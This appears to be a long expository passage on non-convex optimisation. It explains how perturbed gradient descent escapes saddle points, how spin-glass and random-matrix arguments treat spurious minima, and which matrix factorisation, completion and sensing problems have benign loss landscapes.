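The chain delays descent because the offsets have shrunk almost to nothing, and a small random displacement removes the delay. If noise of size 10⁻⁶ resets the offset at every saddle, descent passes each one in about 145 steps and a chain of twenty in about 2,900, instead of 14 million.

Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee, *perturbed gradient descent*, in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*. The algorithm takes ordinary gradient steps until the gradient's norm falls below a threshold, then moves the parameters to a random point in a small ball around their current values and continues with ordinary steps for a fixed period. If the objective has not fallen by a set amount when the period ends, the algorithm stops and returns the point it held before the random move.

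The guarantee concerns an *approximate second-order stationary point*, where the gradient is no longer than ε and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −√(ρε). Here ρ limits how fast the Hessian can change from place to place. With probability 1 − δ, the algorithm finds such a point in a number of steps of order

(L(f(x₀) − f*)/ε²) · log⁴(dL(f(x₀) − f*)/(ε²δ)).

The first factor is, up to a constant, the bound for ordinary descent to reach an approximate stationary point. The number of parameters d appears only inside the logarithm, so going from a thousand parameters to a million multiplies the bound by at most 16. The bound in an earlier analysis of noisy descent, by Ge and colleagues in 2015, grew at least as fast as d⁴, which the same increase multiplies by 10¹².

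Such a small push suffices in many dimensions because the points that fail to escape the saddle fill little of the ball. If two runs start at points in the ball that differ only along the direction of most negative curvature, the gap between them grows by a constant factor at every step. A run cannot travel far without lowering the objective, so if neither run lowered it much, both would stay near the saddle. The gap soon becomes too wide for that, so at least one run must escape. The points that fail to escape therefore form a thin, possibly bent layer, which Jin and colleagues compare to a pancake. In high dimensions, most of the volume of a ball of radius r lies within about r/√d of any flat slice through its centre, so the layer has to be thinner than that for the argument to work. It is, because exponential growth needs only about log d steps to widen a gap of that size enough for one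 run to escape.

Ignoring logarithms, an escape from a saddle takes about L/√(ρε) steps and lowers the objective by about √(ε³/ρ). That is an average drop of about ε²/L per step, the same order as the descent lemma guarantees when the gradient has length ε. A run therefore makes progress at least this fast whether it is on a slope or escaping a saddle.

In 2019, Jin and colleagues simplified the method by adding a little Gaussian noise at every step, with no thresholds to check. They also showed that perturbed SGD needs about 1/ε⁴ steps if each stochastic gradient changes smoothly with the parameters, which matches SGD's bound for reaching any approximate stationary point. Without that assumption, the bound is larger by a factor of d.

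Lee and colleagues caution that SGD's own sampling noise may not replace added noise, because it often has too little variance in some directions and the proofs need some in every direction. *Escaping Saddle-Points Faster under Interpolation-like Conditions* (Roy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) analyses an extreme case in which the sampling noise vanishes at every stationary point, because the mean squared length of the stochastic gradient is at most a constant times the squared length of the true gradient. Perturbed SGD then needs only about 1/ε² gradient estimates instead of 1/ε⁴.

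They motivate this condition with overparameterised networks that can fit every training example. At a minimum with zero loss, every example's gradient is zero. The condition also requires this at saddles, where the loss is still positive, which is a much stronger assumption. At saddles that come from duplicating a neuron, for example, the individual gradients generally cancel out without being zero.

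### Using curvature directly

An algorithm that computes the Hessian can use it to find a direction that leads down from a saddle point. Newton's method with a cubic penalty on the step length reaches an approximate second-order stationary point in about 1/ε^1.5 steps, but a Hessian for a million parameters has 10¹² entries. Methods that need only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which automatic differentiation computes in roughly the time needed for a gradient, take about 1/ε^1.75 steps. Jin and colleagues observed in 2019 that these methods were not widely used because they have nested loops and extra settings to tune.

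More recent proposals adapt both approaches. *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics* (Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on negative Hessian eigenvalues to the objective and uses no noise. With the penalty, a strict saddle of the original objective is generally no longer stationary, and the user can choose how fast the new objective falls. The number of operations per step is proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. The method also requires the lowest eigenvalue to change at a nonzero rate as the parameters move away from the saddle. Mudrik and colleagues argue that this is typical, but the condition fails wherever the objective is symmetric about the saddle, as (x² − y²)/2 and (uv − 1)² are. The gradient of the penalty is also zero at such a saddle, so a run that starts there stays there.

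The other two methods use noise. Qin, Cantoni and Pu (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of Noisy Distributed Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization*, study machines that each hold part of the objective and average their parameters with their neighbours'. Noise on each machine helps the group leave saddles but also pushes their parameters apart. The paper's bounds control both effects and depend polynomially on dimension. Yamamoto, Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Hessian-guided Perturbed Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Escaping Saddle Points*, optimise over probability distributions, which can describe infinitely wide neural networks. They use the Hessian to concentrate the noise in directions of negative curvature, and reach an approximate second-order stationary point in polynomial time.

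### Without negative curvature

None of these guarantees covers degenerate saddles. For example, x²/2 − y⁴/4 has a saddle at the origin, where the gradient is zero and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 1 and 0. The origin is therefore a second-order stationary point, so perturbed gradient descent may stop there without violating its guarantee.

Finding points that satisfy stronger conditions quickly becomes intractable. A point x is a *p-th order local minimum* if, for some constant C, the objective at every nearby point y is at least f(x) − C‖y − x‖ᵖ⁺¹. The origin of x²/2 − y⁴/4 is a third-order local minimum but not a fourth-order one, because the objective falls as the fourth power of the distance along the y-axis. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anandkumar and Ge proved in 2016 that finding a fourth-order local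 minimum can be NP-hard even for well-behaved functions.

At a saddle point, it can be hard to recognise a direction in which the function decreases. When the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, a standard computation finds such a direction. When the first three derivatives all vanish, the algorithm has to determine whether a quartic polynomial in d variables is negative anywhere, and no efficient general method for that is known. Furman and colleagues suggest that highly degenerate saddles of this kind make some functions, such as parity, hard to learn.

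### Learning in stairs

In some networks, descent routinely passes near a series of saddles, each corresponding to something the network has not yet learned. The clearest case is the *deep linear network*, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation function. It can represent only linear functions, but its loss is non-convex.

With two layers, squared error and uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, the network has to reproduce a target matrix, which splits into independent components whose strengths are its singular values s. If the initial weights line up with these components, the loss splits into a sum of terms ½(s − uv)², one for each component, where u and v are that component's weights in the two layers. As with (uv − 1)², the origin is a strict saddle of each term, here with curvature −s. Near it, small weights grow by a factor of 1 + ηs per step,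 so stronger components leave the saddle first.

Suppose the strengths are 4, 2 and 1, every u and v starts at 0.001, and the step size is 0.001. The loss starts at 10.5.

| Strength of component | Steps until half learned | Loss once learned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 1,900 | 2.5 |
| 2 | about 3,600 | 0.5 |
| 1 | about 6,900 | 0 |

The loss curve looks like a staircase. On each flat stretch, descent is near a saddle where the network reproduces the stronger components and ignores the rest. Smaller initial weights make the flat stretches longer. Researchers call this *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, and the tendency to learn simpler functions first is one form of *simplicity bias*. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) states that in two-layer linear networks with small initial weights and vanishingly small steps, descent learns components one by one in order of strength, and each escape takes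 time proportional to 1/s, where s is the strength of the component being learned.

Depth makes the saddles degenerate. With three layers, each term becomes ½(s − uvw)², whose curvature at the origin is zero in every direction. Starting from the same weights of 0.001, the strongest component takes about 250,000 steps to leave the saddle, compared with about 1,900 for two layers.

For non-linear networks, theory explains only part of this behaviour. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists formal results for two-layer non-linear networks on particular kinds of data and, for a broader class of networks, a description of the first saddle that gradient descent reaches after leaving the origin. It describes explaining the whole course of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) addresses the deep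 non-linear case.

The time spent near saddles depends on the optimiser as well as the architecture. Muon is based on *spectral descent*, which keeps the directions of the gradient matrix but makes all its singular values equal. In the example above, every u and v would then grow by 0.001 per step, whatever the strength of its component. The strongest component would finish after roughly 2,000 steps, the next after 1,400 and the weakest after 1,000, because weaker components have less distance to cover. *To Use or not to Use Muon* reports that spectral descent in two-layer linear networks bypasses the saddles in this way and learns all the components at once. However, a network that learns everything together may rely more on spurious features, which happen to predict the answer in the training data but are not reliable elsewhere.

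Sampling noise helps gradient descent leave saddles sooner, but it also affects how Muon learns features. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, find that Muon learns them in parallel when it uses the full data set at each step, but one after another when it uses small batches. They show for deep linear models that, near a saddle, the true gradient is small compared with the sampling noise. The average spectral update is then approximately proportional to the true gradient, so Muon behaves much like ordinary gradient descent.

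## The argument that high-dimensional objectives have few spurious minima

Many researchers expect spurious minima to become rare as an objective gains parameters. The usual argument has four premises:

1. At a stationary point, the objective curves up or down in each of D directions. A minimum needs all of them to curve up, and if each direction is a coin flip, the probability of that is 2⁻ᴰ.
2. In random functions of many variables, the share of downward directions rises with the objective's value, so the few minima lie low.
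3. The losses of neural networks resemble such functions.
4. Descent meets typical stationary points, so it passes the saddles and ends at a low minimum.

Thierry-Mieg (2018), in *Connections between physics, mathematics and deep learning*, uses a coin-flip argument to help explain why training is not constantly trapped in local minima. If the curvature in each direction at a stationary point were independently as likely to be positive as negative, only about one stationary point in 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ would be a minimum for a model with a million parameters.

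### From coin flips to random matrices

The signs of a Hessian's eigenvalues are not independent. Suppose a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has zero-mean Gaussian entries, scaled so that rotation leaves its distribution unchanged. Its eigenvalues are m + r and m − r, where m is the mean of the two diagonal entries and r is never negative. Both are positive only if m exceeds r, which has probability (1 − cos 45°)/2 ≈ 0.146. If the signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability would be 0.25.

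The difference widens quickly with size. In 2006, Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated that all D eigenvalues of such a matrix are positive with probability of about exp(−0.275D²), where 0.275 is (ln 3)/4. They treat the eigenvalues as charged particles on a line, which repel one another while a spring-like force pulls each towards zero. Unconstrained, the particles spread symmetrically around zero with a semicircular density. Forcing them all onto one side squeezes every pair together, and the number of pairs grows as D². The formula is meant for large D, and at D = 2 it gives 0.33 instead of 0.146 because it leaves out terms proportional to D.

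Hessians at stationary points are not matrices of this kind, even for random functions. If they were, minima would be far rarer than the coin flips suggest. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, studied random functions whose values are jointly Gaussian, with correlations that depend only on the distance between points. In such a function, the second derivatives along any two perpendicular axes have a correlation of 1/3, so the eigenvalues can all shift upwards together. A joint shift is much more likely than squeezing them all onto one side. The chance of a shift large enough to make them all positive is about e⁻²ᴰ. Stationary points are also more common where the curvature is strong, because a gradient that changes quickly passes through zero more often. This raises the proportion of minima by a factor of about eᴰ, so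 minima make up about e⁻ᴰ of all stationary points.

| Parameters | Coin flips | Gaussian random function | Gaussian random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹² |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻¹¹⁹³ |

The last two columns are leading-order estimates. The reasoning in the coin-flip argument is wrong, but its answer is roughly the right kind for these functions, since the share of minima falls exponentially with D rather than with D².

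### Why the minima of random functions lie low

In the functions that Bray and Dean studied, the value and the curvature are negatively correlated, so low points tend to curve upwards. The *index* of a stationary point is the share of its Hessian eigenvalues that are negative. Bray and Dean's formulas tie the index to the objective's value, and for a standard choice of correlation (a squared exponential, with the variance of the objective set to D) they give these figures:

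| Objective divided by D | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 0% | 7% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |

With many parameters, stationary points lie very close to this curve. A stationary point at −1 is therefore almost certainly a saddle with a fifth of its directions leading down, and nearly all minima lie near −2 or below.

"Low" here means low compared with other stationary points. Most minima lie at a level that does not depend on the size of the region searched, but a larger region contains more minima, so its deepest one is lower. The global minimum can therefore be much lower than a typical one. These results also rely on approximations for large D. *Expected number density of critical points of smooth Gaussian random fields* (2026) gives explicit formulas for the expected number and height of stationary points in any finite dimension.

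### Early evidence from neural networks

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) tested whether network losses behave like this. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, then searched for stationary points with Newton's method, which is attracted to saddles as well as minima. For MNIST, half of the 200 searches started near points that training had visited and half from random weights. The points they found lay along a curve on which the index rises with the error, as the theory predicts.

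The eigenvalues fitted less well. They shifted downwards as the error rose, but they did not follow the semicircle, and a large cluster lay at zero. Dauphin and colleagues interpreted the cluster as a sign of plateaus around the stationary points. The cluster also means that the losses differ in a basic respect from Gaussian random functions, whose eigenvalues follow a semicircle with no such cluster at zero.

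They then built an optimiser, *saddle-free Newton*, that divides the gradient along each Hessian eigenvector by the absolute value of the corresponding eigenvalue, so that it moves away from saddles. On a network with seven hidden layers, SGD stalled at an error of 1.0, and switching to the new method reduced the error to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69. This is consistent with saddles causing the stall, but doesn't establish it, because the method also speeds up progress on any gently curved slope.

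Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive the resemblance instead of measuring it. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input times the product of the weights along it, or zero if a neuron on the path is switched off. To turn the loss into a random function that physicists had already analysed, they assumed that:

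- every path has its own independent Gaussian input, although all the paths from one input carry the same number;
- every path is switched on with the same probability, independently of the inputs, although in a real network the inputs decide this;
- the network has many redundant weights, and the distinct ones are spread evenly over its connections;
- the sum of the squared weights is fixed.

The result is a *spherical spin glass*, a polynomial with independent Gaussian coefficients, restricted to a sphere and named after a model of disordered magnets. The polynomial's degree H is the number of weight layers. With many variables, all the local minima lie in a band between the global minimum and a threshold of −2√((H − 1)/H) per variable. The stationary points above the threshold are saddles with many downward directions. Choromanska and colleagues called the assumptions "possibly unrealistic".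 Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the analysis beyond ReLU and reported strengths and weaknesses in the spin-glass model.

Choromanska and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks on shrunken MNIST images, with hidden layers of 25 to 500 neurons. The larger networks' test losses varied less from run to run, and the solutions the researchers examined were minima or saddles with an index of around 0.01. But the theory concerns the training loss, and these networks had a single hidden layer, so H = 2 and the spin glass is a quadratic function on a sphere, where all local minima are global. The experiment therefore could not show whether the band of spurious minima predicted for deeper networks exists.

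### Gradient-flat regions

A more serious doubt is whether the early measurements found stationary points at all. Numerical searches cannot reach a gradient of exactly zero, so they look for points where it is very small. They can get stuck at a local minimum of the gradient norm where the gradient is not zero.

The two-valley function x⁴ − 2x² + ax, with adjustable coefficient a, shows how this can happen. At a = 1.6 the right-hand valley has just disappeared, and the only stationary point is the global minimum at x ≈ −1.16. Near x = 0.577, however, the slope falls to 0.06 before rising again. A method that minimises the size of the slope can stop there because the second derivative is zero, so the slope does not change to first order as x moves. Gradient descent on the function itself would continue downhill.

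Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, call a point *gradient-flat* if the Hessian multiplied by the gradient is zero. Network Hessians have many eigenvalues near zero, so such points could be common. Frye and colleagues first checked their search method on a linear network, whose stationary points are known exactly. It recovered the correct relation between loss and index when they accepted only points with a squared gradient length below 10⁻¹⁰. With a looser cut-off, the relation was badly wrong.

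They then ran 100 searches on a small non-linear network with two hidden layers, trained to reproduce MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Only 14% ended at likely stationary points, 28% ended in gradient-flat regions, and the rest ended at neither. Ninety-nine of the searches passed through a point where at least half of the gradient lay in directions that the Hessian maps to almost zero.

Even so, the flattest points from each search reproduced the rising curve of index against loss that Dauphin and colleagues reported. The few likely stationary points did not follow this curve. They all had a low but non-zero index and the same loss as a network whose weights are all zero. Dauphin and colleagues gave no gradient cut-off, so readers cannot tell from their paper which kind of point they found. Frye (2020) concludes in his thesis, *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural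 Network Loss Functions*, that the famous results "need an asterisk".

This removes most of the direct evidence that the stationary points of network losses resemble those of Gaussian random functions, but it does not show that training gets caught in spurious minima. Later proofs that many networks do have spurious minima weaken the case for the resemblance further. Frye also describes a later model that adds a second random matrix to account for the zero eigenvalues. The numerical support for that model came from searches with a squared-gradient cut-off of 10⁻⁶, which is too loose to separate stationary points from gradient-flat ones.

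### Where descent stops

Even if the losses did resemble random functions, the argument would still need a link between the stationary points that exist and the ones where descent ends. Bray and Dean's count gives every stationary point equal weight, and they note that searches starting from low-energy states may find a different mix. Descent almost never ends at a strict saddle, however many there are, so the outcome depends on which minima have large basins.

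Adding up D copies of the two-valley function makes this concrete:

F(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_D), with f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + x.

A point is stationary if every coordinate is at one of the three stationary points of f. There are 3ᴰ such points, of which 2ᴰ are local minima and only one is the global minimum. Local minima therefore make up (2/3)ᴰ of the stationary points, which is 1.7% for 10 parameters and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ for 100. Spurious minima are thus exponentially rare among stationary points, consistent with the argument. Stationary points with more downward directions also have higher values on average.

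Gradient descent still converges to them. It moves each coordinate independently, and from a uniform start in [−2, 2] with a step of 0.05, each coordinate reaches the lower valley with probability 0.57. With 10 coordinates, all of them reach it in 0.35% of runs, and with 100, in fewer than one run in 10²⁴. With 10,000, runs end at an objective value of about −1.20 per coordinate and differ by only about 0.01, while the global minimum is −2.06 per coordinate. Close agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that they are near the global minimum.

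Descent also stops short of the deepest minima in a spherical spin glass, where all the parameters interact, unlike in this example. In *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model* (1993), Cugliandolo and Kurchan analysed descent with a small amount of noise on a polynomial whose terms all have the same degree p, at least 3, when the number of variables is very large. The objective falls ever more slowly towards the threshold given above, with p in place of H, and does not pass it unless the running time grows with the number of variables. Below the threshold, high barriers separate the minima. At the threshold, a typical minimum has a lowest curvature of zero and low barriers around it. Cugliandolo and Kurchan called the deepest minima "quite irrelevant" to this motion.

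Choromanska and colleagues quote a formula for the expected number of stationary points. The formula gives the level of the global minimum, because the expected number vanishes below that level.

| Degree p | Threshold, per variable | Global minimum, per variable | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.633 | −1.657 | 1.5% |
| 10 | −1.897 | −2.135 | 11% |
| 100 | −1.990 | −2.73 | 27% |

The prediction rested on physicists' methods for thirty years. *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* (Sellke, 2023) proved it for noisy descent in continuous time, in the limit of weak noise. The proof shows that the process gets down to the threshold from any starting point, and that it gets no lower in any fixed time if the starting point does not depend on the polynomial's coefficients. The second part relies on an earlier result that no algorithm whose output changes at a bounded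 rate with the coefficients can get below the threshold, so the threshold also limits other algorithms of this kind. Sellke's theorem does not cover descent without noise.

Mixing polynomials of different degrees makes it harder to predict where gradient descent will stop. With a single degree, the curvature at a stationary point depends only on the objective's value there, so the lowest curvature reaches zero at one level. In mixed models, minima whose lowest curvature is zero occur over a range of levels. *Spectral Gap Bounds for Langevin Dynamics in Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses* (2026) summarises work by Folena and colleagues showing that descent from a random start need not settle at the threshold, and that its final level depends on where it began.

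*Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) describes runs that end above or below the threshold, depending on the temperature at which the system was prepared, and lists the exact relation as an open problem.

### When low minima are enough

Part of the argument can be rescued, because the half of Sellke's proof showing that descent gets down to the threshold uses very little about spin glasses. It holds for any objective on the sphere whose first three derivatives are suitably bounded. From any start, descent with weak noise falls at least to about the level of the highest *approximate local minimum*, a point with a small gradient where at most a small fraction of the Hessian's eigenvalues are clearly negative. It gets there in a time that does not depend on the number of variables, and stays at or below that level for an exponentially long time.

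The argument is therefore right that high saddles with many downward directions do not stop noisy descent. But the guarantee depends on the highest approximate minimum, so concluding that descent ends near the global minimum requires showing that no approximate minimum has a high objective value. Showing that such minima are rare is not enough, because an exponentially small share of exponentially many stationary points can still be a very large number, as the 2ᴰ minima of the summed two-valley function demonstrate.

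*Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) counts the stationary points of an actual learning problem instead of relying on an analogy with random functions. The problem is *phase retrieval*, the task of recovering a hidden vector from the absolute values of its inner products with known vectors. The paper applies Bray and Dean's counting formula to the empirical loss, and predicts both the thresholds at which the landscape becomes simple and the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues at stationary points. In simulations of gradient descent, the eigenvalues matched the predictions very well, but the thresholds agreed only qualitatively.

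## Objectives proved to have no spurious local minima

For a few structured objectives, mathematicians can find and classify every stationary point, so they don't need an analogy with random functions. An objective has a *benign landscape* if all its local minima are global and all its other stationary points are strict saddles, which here include local maxima with negative curvature. On such an objective, gradient descent with a small step size from a random start reaches a global minimum with probability one, provided it converges. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) uses the term *partially benign* for objectives with only one of the two properties.

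### A factorisation worked out in full

Let M be a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ and perpendicular unit eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ. The task is to approximate M by xxᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢxⱼ. The objective is a quarter of the squared distance, summed over all entries:

f(x) = ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖².

Chi, Lu and Chen (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, find the objective's stationary points with elementary algebra. The gradient, ‖x‖²x − Mx, is zero when Mx = ‖x‖²x, so either x = 0 or x is an eigenvector of M whose squared length equals its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are all different, the stationary points are 0 and ±√λₖ uₖ for each k.

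The Hessian is ‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ − M, where I is the identity matrix. At ±√λₖ uₖ, the curvature is 2λₖ along uₖ and λₖ − λᵢ along every other eigenvector uᵢ. For k = 1 all of these are positive. For any k with λₖ < λ₁, the curvature along u₁ is λₖ − λ₁, which is negative. At x = 0 the Hessian is −M, so the objective curves downwards in every direction. Since f grows without limit far from the origin, it has a global minimum, which must be at ±√λ₁ u₁. These two points have the same value of f, so every local minimum is global.

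The eigenvectors of the 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 are the coordinate axes e₁ and e₂.

| Stationary point | Objective | Curvature along e₁ | Curvature along e₂ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | −3 | −1 | Local maximum |
| ±e₂ | 2.25 | −2 | 2 | Strict saddle |
| ±√3 e₁ | 0.25 | 6 | 2 | Global minimum |

The lowest value is above zero because xxᵀ has rank one and M has rank two. With x = (a, b), the objective is ¼[(a² − 3)² + 2a²b² + (b² − 1)²]. If a were fixed at 0, b = ±1 would minimise the objective. Letting a vary turns these points into saddles, as a second variable did for the ring-shaped objective earlier.

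The landscape stays benign if the top two eigenvalues are equal, though the global minima then form a connected set. The gap between the eigenvalues affects how fast gradient descent converges. Chi and colleagues prove that close to a global minimum, with a step size of 1/(4.5λ₁), each step multiplies the distance to it by at most 1 − (λ₁ − λ₂)/(18λ₁). This guarantees that the distance halves every 19 steps for eigenvalues 3 and 1, but only about every 3,700 steps for 3 and 2.99.

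*The Global Optimization Geometry of Low-Rank Matrix Optimization* (2017) shows that the objective for approximating a rectangular matrix by UVᵀ also has no spurious minima and only strict saddles. This holds whether r, the number of columns in U and in V, is equal to, above or below the rank of the target.

### Linear networks

Training a linear network with one hidden layer is a factorisation problem in which the product of two weight matrices is fitted to data. In 1989, Baldi and Hornik proved that, under some conditions on the data, every local minimum of the squared-error loss is global if the network has as many outputs as inputs and a narrower hidden layer. They conjectured that the same held for deeper linear networks.

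Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved the conjecture for any depth and any layer widths. For an input matrix X and a target matrix Y, the theorem assumes that the input dimension is at least as large as the output dimension, that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, and that the matrix Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ, which describes how the best linear predictions vary, has distinct eigenvalues. Under these assumptions, every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a saddle.

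In a linear network with one hidden layer, all the saddles are strict. With two or more, some are degenerate, so the landscape is only partially benign. In the earlier three-layer objective ½(s − uvw)², the saddle at the origin is degenerate, but those with u = w = 0 and v ≠ 0 are strict because the Hessian there has eigenvalues sv and −sv. Kawaguchi showed that a saddle is strict if the product of the weight matrices between the first and last has the highest rank that the hidden widths allow. In this example, that condition is v ≠ 0.

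Later work simplified the conditions. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) requires only that X and Y have full row rank. It first shows that each local minimum of the deep network corresponds to a local minimum of a simpler problem, in which one chooses the product of the weight matrices directly, subject to a limit on its rank. It then shows that the simpler problem has no spurious minima. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) allows any convex differentiable loss in place of squared error, if the hidden layers are at least as wide as either the input layer or the output layer. The loss must be differentiable because a convex loss with kinks can give a deep linear network spurious minima.

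Kawaguchi also stated a version for ReLU networks, but it keeps the spin-glass model's assumptions about how paths through the network are switched on. Its loss compares the target with the output averaged over the switching, which removes the non-linearity. The result therefore reduces to the linear theorem and does not conflict with the spurious minima of real ReLU networks.

### Matrix completion

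In *matrix completion*, only some entries of a low-rank matrix are known, as when a recommender system has each user's ratings for a few films. The objective is the sum of squared errors over the observed entries. The eigenvector argument no longer works, because with entries missing, setting the gradient to zero no longer gives Mx = ‖x‖²x.

Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, found an argument that still works when some entries of the matrix are unobserved. They first assume that every entry of M = zzᵀ is observed, where z has length 1, and consider any local minimum x.

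1. The gradient is zero, so its inner product with x is zero, which gives (x·z)² = ‖x‖⁴.
2. The curvature along z cannot be negative, which gives ‖x‖² + 2(x·z)² ≥ 1. Since (x·z)² is at most ‖x‖², it follows that ‖x‖² ≥ ⅓.
3. The inner product of the gradient with z is also zero, which gives (x·z)(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0. By the first two steps x·z is not zero, so ‖x‖ = 1, and then the first step gives x = ±z.

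Each of the three steps uses a sum over the entries of a matrix. If each entry is observed independently with probability p, the sum over the observed entries is close to p times the full sum, so the steps still hold approximately. A longer proof makes the conclusion exact and extends it to rank r. For a d × d matrix, this proof requires p to be at least 1/d times a polynomial in r, log d and two quantities that measure how evenly the target is spread.

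One of those quantities concerns *incoherence*, meaning that no row of the factor Z, where M = ZZᵀ, is much larger than average. Without incoherence, a matrix could have all its nonzero entries in one small corner, and a random sample of its entries would be mostly zeros. The objective also needs a penalty on large rows of X. The theorem covers positive semidefinite targets, which are those of the form ZZᵀ.

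The random pattern of observations matters too. Take z = (1, 0.1, 1) and suppose we know every entry of the 3 × 3 matrix zzᵀ except the top right one and its mirror image. The known entries determine the missing one, because a rank-one matrix must have 0.1 × 0.1/0.01 = 1 there. Yet if we fit xxᵀ to the known entries, half the sum of squared errors has spurious local minima at x = ±(1, 0, −1), where its value is about 0.02 and the missing entry comes out as −1. Any continuous path from there to a global minimum must change the sign of the first or last coordinate, and the objective is at least 0.51 when either is zero.

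*Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) constructs large families of matrix completion problems with spurious local minima. It starts with a matrix whose missing entries allow many sign patterns to fit the observed entries exactly, then changes the matrix slightly so that only one pattern still does. The other solutions have positive curvature in every direction, so they remain as spurious minima after the change. For an n × n matrix of rank r, there can be at least 2ⁿ⁻²ʳ − 1 spurious minima, not counting symmetric copies, or 262,143 for a 20 × 20 matrix of rank one.

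### Matrix sensing

In *matrix sensing*, each measurement is a weighted sum of all the matrix's entries, with known weights, instead of a single entry. The usual condition on the measurements is the *restricted isometry property* (RIP) with constant δ. It holds if, after rescaling, the sum of the squared measurements of every matrix of rank up to 2r lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the sum of its squared entries. With δ = 0, the objective would be the full factorisation objective. For an n₁ × n₂ matrix, measurements with random Gaussian weights satisfy the RIP with high probability once their number exceeds a constant times r(n₁ + n₂)/δ².

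Early proofs for symmetric targets showed that δ below 1/5 rules out spurious minima. For rank-one targets, Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei (2019), in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*, raised the limit to 1/2 and showed that it can go no higher. The counterexample at exactly 1/2 comes from Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?* The target is a 2 × 2 matrix with a single 1 in the top left corner, and three measurements give the objective

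2(a² − 1)² + 8a²b² − 2b² + 2b⁴, with x = (a, b).

The global minima are (±1, 0), with value 0. At (0, ±0.707) the value is 1.5, the gradient is zero and the curvatures are 0 and 8. These points are degenerate saddles, though Zhang and colleagues call them spurious local minima. Along the curve b² = ½ − 2a² the objective equals 1.5 − 6a⁴, so it decreases very slowly near them. Stochastic gradient descent from random Gaussian starts failed to find a global minimum within 1,000 steps in 12.1% of 100,000 runs, and the failed runs probably needed more steps to escape the saddles.

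Slightly increasing the weight on the measurement of the off-diagonal entry, so that 8a²b² becomes 10a²b², changes the curvatures to 2 and 8 and makes the point a spurious local minimum. The constant δ rises to 0.6. The three measurements still determine all three distinct entries of a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix, so solving linear equations would recover the target. The spurious minimum therefore comes from uneven weighting, not from missing information.

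These limits are demanding. For matrices of equal size, δ < 1/5 requires the largest response to be less than 1.5 times the smallest, and δ < 1/2 requires it to be less than 3 times the smallest. Zhang and colleagues put this ratio at between 100 and 10,000 for non-random measurements in real applications. *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing* (2026) likewise calls the requirements on the number and uniformity of measurements quite stringent.

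The theorems give sufficient conditions, but in practice descent often succeeds on problems that do not meet them. In one test, Zhang and colleagues built a 12 × 12 problem of rank two with δ of about 0.97 and a deliberate spurious minimum. Runs started at that minimum stayed there, but all 1,000 runs from random starts recovered the target.

Searching with more columns than the true rank raises the limit on the restricted isometry constant δ, but it can also create spurious minima. McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, show that the limit is 1/(1 + √(r*/r)) for r columns and true rank r*, which is 1/2 when r = r* and 2/3 when r = 4r*. However, the restricted isometry property must then hold for all matrices of rank up to r + r*, and δ cannot decrease as that set grows. They construct measurements for which the landscape is benign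 at the true rank but has a spurious minimum at a higher one.

The same pattern occurred when McRae and Zhang tried to recover 50 × 51 matrices of rank two from 475 Gaussian measurements. The landscape seemed benign with two columns, spurious minima appeared with slightly more, and they disappeared again with more still.

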